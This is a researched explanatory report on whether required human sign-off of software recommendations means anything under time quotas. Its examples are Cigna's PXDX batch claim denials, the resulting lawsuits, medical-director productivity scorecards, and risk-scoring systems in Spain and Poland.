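# Human sign-off on automated decisions under time quotas: insurance denials and military targets

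## What a required human sign-off is for, and how much time it gets

Software now proposes many decisions that seriously affect people, such as whether an insurer pays for an operation or whether the police protect a woman from a violent ex-husband. Laws and internal policies often require a person to give formal approval, called a *sign-off*, before the proposal can take effect. The best-known disputes about sign-offs involve the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth and the Israeli military. Cigna's PXDX process let doctors sign claim denials in batches. Plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff had to stay close to the forecasts of a tool named nH Predict. According to anonymous accounts, Israeli officers approved targets marked by a system named Lavender.

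In such disputes, a rule requires a human decision and a human does sign, yet the software's proposal almost always stands. Figures from two European public systems show this pattern. Spanish police question victims of domestic violence, and a program named VioGén uses the answers to score the risk of further abuse. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence contradicts it. They accept it about 95% of the time, officials told the New York Times, in a report republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may come from a 2014 study, which AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites for the same share. In Poland, job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's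 *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, show that they changed the result in just under 1 case in 100.

A low *override rate* (the share of all recommendations that reviewers change) may mean that the software is usually right, or it may reflect *nominal review*, which meets the formal requirement but has almost no chance of changing the outcome. The Spanish figures are consistent with either explanation. About 8% of the women whom VioGén scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm, but a low score does not mean no risk. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low. Because the review looked only at cases that ended in death, it cannot show how often officers missed something they could have seen. The government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain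 overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### What the signature is supposed to do

Policymakers seldom say why they want a person to sign off. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine possible roles for that person, some of which have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs. The three roles that matter most here are catching errors, weighing facts the software lacks, and making someone answerable.

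MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud, is a cautionary example of automation without human review to catch errors. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often to mailboxes they didn't check. When they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement at any point. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings that a person had reviewed. Human review seems to have helped, although the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. It was still a poor safeguard, because so many of the reviewed findings were wrong.

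Weighing missing facts is a different task, because the software may have made no mistake. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is sensible for most patients, but it makes the estimate useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and only a doctor who knows about the refusal will adjust it. A reviewer who sees only the program's inputs cannot do this, however carefully they check the calculation.

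Accountability means that a named person can face questions, and blame, for the outcome. The other two jobs, spotting errors and spotting unusual circumstances, take minutes of attention, whereas a signature assigns responsibility in a second, even if the signer has read nothing. An organisation can therefore have a fully accountable signer who catches no errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises such policies for assuming, without examining the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Enough time is the most obvious requirement for effective oversight, and the easiest to calculate.

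### From data to appeal

A *claim* is a request that an insurer pay for care, usually after the patient has received it, and a *denial* is the insurer's refusal. Some treatments need the insurer's approval beforehand, which is called *prior authorization*. In either case, the insurer may assess *medical necessity*, which means whether the treatment is clinically justified and therefore covered. A *medical director* is a doctor whom the insurer employs to decide whether claims meet its medical criteria. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of the US public insurance for older people, made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to the health policy research group KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*).

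A case follows much the same path at an insurer as at a job centre. Staff collect data and enter it into a system, which produces a recommendation. The recommendation waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it and signs or changes it. The amount of the underlying file shown on the reviewer's screen varies. The decision then takes effect. For example, the insurer doesn't pay the hospital, or the job seeker loses access to a training course. Someone who objects may be able to appeal.

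Information can be lost well before a reviewer sees the case. Polish clerks asked people what their main obstacle to finding work was, then had to record the answer as one of 22 preset options. Anyone reading the record later could see which option the clerk had chosen but not what the person had said.

A slower review on appeal could correct a hasty decision, but few people appeal. Insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and customers appealed fewer than 1% of them, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed. For prior authorization, the *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, is often higher. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices,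 but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts it at 67% in Medicare Advantage for 2025, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in the federal marketplace. These rates don't show what share of all denials are wrong, because people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win and, as KFF points out, a reversal can also mean that the original request lacked documents the doctor later supplied. Other systems offer less recourse. Someone killed in an air strike cannot appeal, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the Polish profiling law gave job seekers no way to challenge the computer's decision, although many of them complained about the outcome under administrative law.

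### Minutes per case

The average time available for one case is

t = R × H / N

where R is the number of reviewers, H the hours each of them spends reviewing, and N the number of cases in the same period. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and peer review, states the matter as a constraint: volume multiplied by the time each item needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Past that point some items go unread, or each gets a thinner reading. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The division itself is hardly controversial. What needs evidence is how quickly reviewers start missing things as t shrinks.

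Suppose a share e of the recommendations is wrong, and a reviewer with time t catches a share d(t) of the wrong ones. This d(t) is the *detection rate*. The share of all cases that are still wrong after sign-off is then

e × (1 − d(t))

on the generous assumption that reviewers never spoil a correct recommendation. To get numbers out of this one needs a shape for d(t). Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on the time people spend checking AI output, borrows one from search theory: d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of looking catch the most, and each further minute adds less.

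A hypothetical department has ten reviewers, who each review cases for six hours a day. One recommendation in ten is wrong, and κ is five minutes. The company then automates the step before review, and the department's daily caseload rises from 300 to 3,000 with the same ten reviewers.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 300 | 3,000 |
| Time per case | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Detection rate | 91% | 21% |
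| Errors caught | 27 | 64 |
| Errors left | 3 | 236 |
| Override rate | 9.1% | 2.1% |

Ten times as many cases produce almost 87 times as many wrong decisions. The figures management sees still look fairly good, because reviewers correct more than twice as many errors a day as before and the override rate has dropped, as it would if the software had improved. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect and get no feedback from the ones they miss.

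Even if better software also cut the error rate tenfold, to one in a hundred, about 24 wrong decisions would get through each day, up from 3. Restoring the twelve-minute review would take a hundred reviewers.

The curve is a simplification, and real reviewers could catch more or fewer errors than it predicts. If opening and reading a file takes two minutes, a reviewer with 72 seconds misses every error that only the file would reveal. But a reviewer who can tell at a glance which cases are doubtful may skim the rest and spend the saved time on those, and would then do better than the table suggests.

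### Quotas, targets and batches

Volume is one way to run out of time. An employer can also ration attention directly, by any of three means.

A *time quota* is a reviewer's target for cases per hour or minutes per case. It fixes t, the time per case, regardless of staffing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, states that review is effective only if the time allowed for a decision exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. A quota that allows less time than that fails this condition, even in a well-staffed department.

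*Batch sign-off* means approving many proposed decisions with one action. A doctor who spends five minutes on a list of a hundred cases spends an average of three seconds on each. If the screen shows only the list, the doctor spends no time on the underlying files.

An *agreement target* sets how closely staff decisions must match what the software predicted or recommended. It does not change t, but it influences whether a reviewer who has found an error acts on it. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong and the employer wants staff to agree with the software in 95% of cases. A reviewer who finds all ten errors in a hundred cases can correct only five of them without missing the target, and extra hours would not change that. The detection rate in the formula therefore has to count only the errors that a reviewer both notices and changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*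 (2026) accordingly lists among its principles of oversight that overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric".

These pressures can combine, and they can arise without a written policy. AlgorithmWatch's account of the Polish job centres mentions neither a formal quota nor an agreement target. Accepting the computed profile was quicker and safer for the clerks, who mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

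### When a short look is enough

A fast signature can still be a good decision, because many cases are easy. Among the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying in-network claims in 2024, 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% were medical necessity, according to KFF. A reviewer can spot a duplicate bill quickly and without medical training. It is hard to say how many denials are that simple, because the largest category, at 36%, was "other", and the mix varies a great deal between plans. At Molina Healthcare of Mississippi, for example, medical necessity made up 38% of the reasons. The response times that insurers now have to publish do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a case. The median for a standard prior authorization request in 2025 was about a day, according to KFF, but that measures the wait from request to answer,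 and a case could spend most of that time in the queue.

Fast approvals are suspicious when the machine is known to make errors. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". But skipping the check can be sensible if errors are rare enough. Lijo calculates the threshold by dividing the time a check takes by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to repair one caught in time. If a check takes five minutes, a repair takes ten and dealing with a missed error takes 600, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong.

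An organisation that wants to rely on this has to know its error rate. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 audited cases in a row without an error to establish, at 95% confidence, that the rate is that low. The organisation also has to count losses that fall on other people. Lijo notes that someone else often bears the loss from a missed error, and in insurance this is frequently the patient. Suppose only 60 of those 600 minutes fall on the insurer. The same formula puts its threshold at 10%, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would stop checking software that gets one case in ten wrong.

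## Signing denials in batches: Cigna's PXDX process

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has reported that it covers or administers plans for 18 million people. More than a decade ago it adopted PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a process in which its medical directors sign denials of payment for certain tests and treatments in batches. PXDX became widely known on 25 March 2023, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The reporters had seen internal spreadsheets and presentations and had interviewed former Cigna executives and doctors, some of them anonymously. Cigna called their work "biased and incomplete".

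### From a list to a signed denial

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, developed the process with his team. It works as follows:

1. A patient has a test. The doctor or laboratory then bills Cigna, giving a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the codes with a list that pairs each procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary.
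3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software flags the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the denials electronically, many at a time.
6. Cigna sends out a letter refusing payment.

Accounts differ on what a medical director does before signing. Muney told ProPublica that PXDX claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". A former Cigna doctor, speaking anonymously, said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna replied that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate.

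Cigna gave a fuller account two years later in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that its lawyers wrote with lawyers for the patients suing it. According to Cigna's part of the filing, the medical director reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could then approve the denial. In both this account and the former employees' account, the medical director does not open the patient's file. The accounts differ on whether directors considered even the few facts that came with the claim. Two former Cigna doctors complained that those facts omitted basic details such as the patient's race and gender.

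Cigna needed a doctor's signature because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A former executive who helped conceive PXDX, also speaking anonymously, recalled thinking that it might fall into "a legal gray zone" but said Cigna's lawyers approved it.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

The internal documents show that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending four minutes on each claim, still a short time to read a medical record, would have taken 20,000 hours, the equivalent of about 60 doctors working full time for two months.

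A few people signed most of the denials. Cigna sends its medical directors monthly scorecards that show how fast they clear PXDX cases. ProPublica reported three doctors' totals for two months in early 2022. The hours in this table assume that each doctor worked at the average speed.

| | PXDX denials | Hours at 1.2 seconds each | Hours at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheryl Dopke | 121,000 | 40 | 8,070 |
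| Richard Capek | over 80,000 | 27 | 5,330 |
| Paul Rossi | over 63,000 | 21 | 4,200 |
| All Cigna doctors | over 300,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

The overall figure appears to cover the same two months. If it does, these three doctors signed well over four-fifths of the denials. None of them responded to the reporters.

Cigna disputes the average of 1.2 seconds. In the 2025 filing, its lawyers called the number inaccurate and said evidence gathered for the lawsuit would show this, but they did not offer another. Dopke's total sets an upper limit that does not depend on that average. A doctor who spent 40 hours a week on nothing but PXDX denials for two months would have had about ten seconds for each of 121,000 claims. The true average could therefore be several times higher than ProPublica's and still leave no time to read more than a few codes.

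This calculation depends on the totals being denials. The spreadsheet lists the number of cases each director handled in a column headed "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these were all denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

### Why Cigna used to pay small claims without looking

Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim on medical grounds can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, because a nurse usually screens the claim before a medical director reviews it. The services on the PXDX list typically cost about the same. Muney said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay these claims than to check whether it had to. Denying them became worthwhile once a denial cost almost nothing.

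A 2014 corporate presentation shows how Cigna weighed adding one procedure to the list, a test of the autonomic nervous system that doctors use to look for nerve damage from diabetes or autoimmune disease. The test takes about an hour, involves no needles and costs a few hundred dollars. Cigna was then paying every claim for it, whatever the diagnosis. The staff who prepared the presentation estimated that adding the test would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, and would save roughly $2.4 million a year in medical costs. They also expected "a negative customer experience" and possibly higher costs for patients, but Cigna added the test.

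Cigna expected to save about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review had cost even $200, reviewing all 17,800 claims would have cost almost $3.6 million, more than the expected saving, so the plan only made financial sense if Cigna skipped the ordinary review.

That does not explain why the review had to be so short. Spending four minutes on each of those 17,800 claims would take about 1,190 hours a year, less than one full-time doctor works. Cigna could have paid for those hours and kept most of the $2.4 million, although four minutes would probably not be enough to get records from the patient's own doctor. Muney thought reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors, which "adds administrative expense to medicine".

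Appeals cost money too, but in another corporate document Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look at the other 285,000 decisions again. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". Howrigon had no part in developing PXDX and was explaining the incentive, not describing a written Cigna policy.

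### Cigna's reply

In July 2023, Cigna defended PXDX in a press release, *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments* (Cigna, 2023), and in more detail on a web page, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. The company describes PXDX as a simple way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. It argues that these services are medically necessary only for specific diagnoses and are too simple to need prior authorization. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that the ones it refuses make up less than 1% of all the claims it receives.

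If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, about five million claims went through PXDX in those two months, and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without making anyone wait for review. That would be a benefit wherever Cigna had previously held claims for review. But Cigna was already paying every claim for the nerve test, so adding the test to the list could only produce denials. Howrigon made the same objection about PXDX in general: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't." The 94% figure also doesn't show whether Cigna was right to deny the other 6%.

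Cigna is correct that PXDX does not stop anyone from getting treatment, because the software checks the claim after the patient has had the test. But a denial can affect who pays. Cigna says that most patients face no extra cost, because doctors and laboratories in its network should not bill them for services denied under PXDX. Patients who go outside the network lack this protection, and Cigna's lawyers acknowledged in the 2025 filing that some of them may have received bills. The 2014 presentation had already mentioned the risk of higher costs for patients.

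The company also objects to descriptions of PXDX as artificial intelligence, saying that the software only matches codes, using "simple sorting technology", and involves no machine learning. Nothing in the reporting contradicts this. Cigna also denies that PXDX is an algorithm, both in the press release and in its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025). But checking codes against a list by a fixed rule is an algorithm in the usual sense of the word, if a very simple one. In the same answer, Cigna admits that it has used PXDX to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The value of a medical director's sign-off depends little on whether the proposed denial came from a list or a neural network.

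Cigna compares PXDX to Medicare. It says that when a doctor bills Medicare without an appropriate diagnosis code, Medicare refuses the claim administratively and the doctor cannot discuss it with another doctor, whereas Cigna's medical directors are available to talk. According to ProPublica, Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. If so, the comparison weakens Cigna's case. A clerk or a computer can establish that a code is not acceptable, but Cigna told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, which is a medical judgment.

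Muney and Cigna also disagree about who gained from PXDX. Muney said that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and was certain that it had helped insurers' profits. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers and their staff, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna's account is plausible for the many plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ProPublica later noted that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

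### What a patient file would have added

In ICD10monitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, Ronald Hirsch, a physician who has worked as a medical necessity reviewer, comes close to arguing that a doctor doesn't need to apply Cigna's list case by case if the list is medically sound. Hirsch has little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer refuse claims they should pay, but thinks ProPublica picked a poor example. Hirsch compares the signed denials to a paycheck signed by the chief executive. Employees don't assume that the chief executive checked the sum, because everyone knows that a payroll system did. A medical director who helped write the coverage policy could sign the denials in the same way.

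Payroll software, however, usually has all the facts it needs, while PXDX has only the codes on the bill. When those codes don't match the list, there may have been no good reason for the test, in which case the denial is right. But the patient may also have had an accepted reason that the doctor's office coded wrongly or left out. Neither the software nor a medical director who sees only the codes can distinguish the two cases, whether the director spends one second on the claim or ten minutes. The patient's file could show which case it is.

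Cigna's reply suggests that the second situation is common enough to plan for. Cigna tells doctors that they can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that it will then pay automatically. Only the paperwork changes, while the patient's condition and the test stay the same. This is a quick remedy if the doctor's office reads the letter and acts on it, but a patient can't do it alone.

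The list may also leave out a legitimate reason for a test. Cigna could find such gaps by having doctors study a sample of refused claims, and correcting the list would then fix the error for everyone with that diagnosis. This is easier with a fixed list than with most software, because the list rejects the same combination of codes every time. But studying a sample does not help patients with unusual circumstances, who need individual review the most.

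The opening case in ProPublica's story shows how hard it is to say what a longer review would have achieved. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test in a letter signed by Dopke, who denied about 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

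Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial. This review was presumably fuller than the original one, since the doctor's letter refers to van Terheyden's records. The doctor wrote that the records "did not show you had a previously documented Vitamin D deficiency". As van Terheyden pointed out, it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. He then asked for an external review. In late June 2022, seven months after the test, an independent doctor found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid for it.

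Hirsch objects that nobody has published the diagnosis code on the bill, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim met Cigna's policy, which accepts more than 200 codes for vitamin D tests. The only known details are that the laboratory billed $1,126 for several tests and that Cigna refused only this one. Hirsch also points out that the external reviewer justified the test by its result, which the doctor could not have known when ordering it. This criticism is fair, because a test can find something even if nobody had good reason to order it. The case is good evidence that a denial made in seconds can take months to reverse, but much weaker evidence that opening the file would have prevented the denial, since the Cigna doctor who did refer to the records reached the same decision.

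Appeal results for all PXDX denials would be more informative than one patient's story. In 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, asked Cigna in a letter for the number of PXDX denials, the number each medical director signed, and how often patients appealed and won. She also asked for every memo analysing whether the process was legal. She noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. If PXDX denials were similar, she argued, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

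That condition is very uncertain, because prior authorization concerns more complex treatments that patients haven't had yet. Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain PXDX to regulators. Several state insurance departments told ProPublica they wanted to look more closely at such practices, and the two organisations that accredit American health insurers opened investigations.

### The March 2025 ruling

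Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. By the time of their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) there were six plaintiffs, who wanted to represent everyone in the same position. They made three claims:

- Cigna owed them benefits under their health plans. They brought this claim under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans.
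- Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the duty under ERISA to run the plans in the members' interest and according to their terms. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the plaintiffs alleged that software had decided instead.
- Cigna had broken California's Unfair Competition Law by violating a state rule that only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

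Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Judges deciding such a request generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Judge Dale Drozd did this in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The order includes the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds only as allegations, which the plaintiffs took from ProPublica's article, so it does not confirm either figure.

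Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for benefits because none had identified a term in their plan that entitled them to payment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasound scans, but that policy contains Cigna's guidelines for deciding claims, which do not necessarily match the plan's terms. The plaintiffs came closest when they alleged that the plan documents oblige Cigna to provide benefits for "covered health services", but Drozd found this too general. The court has therefore not decided whether Cigna should have paid for any of the treatments.

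Three plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow, also lacked *standing* for the other two claims, which requires an injury traceable to the conduct they were suing over. Cigna argued that it had never used PXDX on their insurance claims. Drozd looked at evidence because this was a factual dispute he could examine at this stage. Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, declared that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter listing the services, diagnosis codes and coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for the three. The plaintiffs replied that Cigna often concealed its use of PXDX, but they had no evidence for this.

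Drozd accepted Cigna's account that PXDX had played no part in refusing the three plaintiffs' claims, including the claim of the patient the best-known PXDX lawsuit is named after. The three could still sue for unpaid benefits because Cigna had refused their claims, but they could not challenge PXDX.

Drozd held that another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late to bring claims for benefits and unfair competition. Cigna had refused payment in 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit. Rentsch said that he learned about PXDX only from ProPublica's article, but the complaint stated that a denial letter from 2016 had mentioned it. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on when a person actually knew of the breach, and receiving a letter does not prove actual knowledge.

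The most important part of the ruling for human sign-off concerns the plans' promise that a medical director would decide. Cigna argued that the plaintiffs' own allegation, that doctors were using PXDX to deny claims in batches, meant doctors were making the decisions as the plans required. Drozd rejected this argument, finding that the plain language of the plans conflicted with Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

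When a plan's terms are unclear, courts often defer to the interpretation of the company that runs it. Drozd assumed that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard and still held that its interpretation was an abuse of discretion.

Cigna used the same argument against the claim under California law, and it failed for the same reason. Here Drozd also mentioned the time spent on each request. On the plaintiffs' account, the doctors did not make the decisions, and at an average of 1.2 seconds they "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". Drozd did not say in the order how many seconds would be enough. If the evidence shows that Cigna's medical directors did consider each claim before signing, his description of someone pushing a button will no longer apply.

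After the ruling, Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas could pursue the claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and Dababneh and Abbas could also pursue the unfair competition claim. Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite the failed parts, but they chose not to. Their remaining case is about how Cigna made its decisions, and they want the court to order Cigna to stop making them that way. Showing that its list was medically correct would not be a complete defence, because Cigna can deny a claim correctly and still break a promise that a medical director will make the decision.

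### Where the lawsuits stand

The next major question is whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of a whole class of patients. They say they can because Cigna treated everyone's claims the same way. Cigna's lawyers replied in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* that the reason for a denial differs from service to service, "and indeed, from claim to claim". They added that some patients appealed and others didn't, and that some never owed anything. This argument is slightly awkward for a company that processed these claims in bulk, although the list does contain different criteria for each service.

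The court's *Minute Order* (2026) of April gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to file their brief for class certification. In August, both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking to move this deadline to 29 October, because one of Cigna's witnesses could not testify until mid-October. Under their proposed schedule, Cigna's opposition would be due on 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

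By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The filing names only two remaining plaintiffs, Dababneh and Rentsch. Because Rentsch's claim for unfair competition came too late, the California part of the case appears to depend on Dababneh alone.

A parallel case, Snyder v. Cigna, began in a federal court in Connecticut on 2 November 2023 and makes similar allegations under ERISA and state unfair competition laws. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the plaintiffs had relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood the process, according to Law360's case page, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The two sides began exchanging evidence that month.

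Other patients have sued over PXDX in Connecticut. Healthcare Dive reported on a lawsuit from August 2023, and BenefitsPRO (2024) on one that Andrew Sachs, a Cigna customer from Nevada, filed in March 2024. But by May 2025, Snyder was the only related case the lawyers in California knew to be active. The plaintiffs in Snyder and in the California case now share much of their evidence. Cigna is using the same document searches for both cases, and each of its witnesses testifies only once.

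## Scorecards and minutes per case: how a quota reaches the reviewer

Cigna's doctors could sign PXDX denials in seconds because they never opened the patient's file. In the company's ordinary reviews, medical directors get the file but have only a few minutes to read it. The fullest account of this time pressure comes from Debby Day, a doctor who joined Cigna in 2005 and retired in 2022. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases ...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, draws on emails, a phone call Day recorded, two internal Cigna spreadsheets and interviews with other former medical directors.

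Day reviewed cases that Cigna's nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. The proposals in front of her came from nurses, not software, but she had the same job as any reviewer: to sign the recommendation or change it. She read guidelines, studies and medical records before she agreed. By her account, the files got worse after Cigna moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines. She remembered three mistakes in particular:

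- In the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had entered the mother as the patient.
- A nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip.
- Cigna had refused a test as unnecessary for a patient with a sexually transmitted disease. The patient had toenail fungus.

A doctor who read only the nurse's recommendation would probably have missed all three. Someone at Cigna evidently missed the third, because it reached Day as an appeal. These are Day's recollections, and nobody has published an error rate for the files. However, a fellow medical director complained to her by email that the overseas nurses' reports were "messes".

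### From allotted minutes to a score

Cigna assigned each type of case a *handle time*, the number of minutes an employer allots or records for it. In early 2022 this was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its medical directors took, but Day and others understood them as the maximum. For comparison, ProPublica cites court testimony in a lawsuit involving the insurer Aetna that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. That allows 12 minutes per case in a 2,000-hour working year.

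Cigna's monthly scorecard was a spreadsheet that it shared with more than 70 of its doctors, so each could see the others' figures. Besides the case counts, it gave a percentage for each doctor, which Cigna called Day's "productivity level" when it told her to work faster. Cigna would not tell the reporters how it calculated this percentage, so they looked for a formula that fitted the numbers:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

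For a doctor who handles several types of case, the top line is the sum over all types. The formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed and was within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. A wrong formula would be unlikely to fit so well. Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but would not say what was wrong with either.

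For a doctor who handles only prior authorizations, the score is the four allotted minutes divided by the minutes taken.

| Minutes taken per case | Cases in eight hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 100% |
| 5 | 96 | 80% |
| 5.7 | 84 | 70% |
| 7 | 69 | 57% |
| 10 | 48 | 40% |

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors. If she failed, she could lose her job. Assuming the allotments were the same then as in 2022, a doctor needs to average under six minutes per prior authorization to reach 70%. A doctor who takes seven minutes falls 15 cases a day short. If meetings take up one hour of an eight-hour day, the doctor has only five minutes per case to meet the target.

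Cigna described the metric differently, as a measure of how much time a medical director spent on work involving medical judgment instead of meetings or training. The formula multiplies cases by average minutes, so it fits that description only for a doctor who works at the average pace. For a slower doctor, it understates the time spent on cases. A doctor who spends all day on prior authorizations at seven minutes each scores 57%, the same as one who takes the average four minutes per case and spends 43% of the day in meetings.

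### What depended on the score

In a February 2019 email, Day's manager told her that transaction volume was among the factors "we use to determine merit raises, bonus" and stock awards. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that it did not tie medical directors' pay to denials or handle time. That answer doesn't mention transaction volume, so it doesn't directly contradict the email. But if the reporters' formula is right, the difference between volume and handle time matters little, because a doctor with fixed hours can only raise volume by spending less time on each case.

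Cigna also said it used the spreadsheet mainly to check that it had enough medical directors, not to evaluate them. It later added that managers might use the number as "one data point" if a doctor was "a significant outlier". Day hardly fit that description in early 2022, when a third of her peers had lower scores in January and a quarter did in February. She may have been further behind in 2020, when reaching 70% would have been a big jump.

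Day kept asking how Cigna measured quality. She said she and others had asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. In the recorded call, her supervisor said that "nobody's asking you not to do quality work" but returned to her productivity, which he said they didn't have much time to raise. When Day appealed to human resources, an employee replied that her supervisor valued her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to".

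Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose view doesn't represent its medical directors, and says it looked into her concerns and found no wrongdoing. The emails and the recording confirm, independently of Day's memory, that her managers talked about speed, but not that the target led to wrongful denials. Day refused to work faster. She became depressed, took a months-long leave during which she worked part time, and retired in the late spring of 2022. Cigna has since said it was "reassessing" the use of the spreadsheet because it had caused "inadvertent confusion".

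### Whether a time quota favours denials

Day said the target made doctors careless and also made them refuse care: "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." Cigna replied that this made no sense, because it would be "far quicker to approve all claims". It said a doctor who denies a request has to look more deeply at the clinical data, draft a letter and sometimes consult a senior colleague or phone the patient's doctor.

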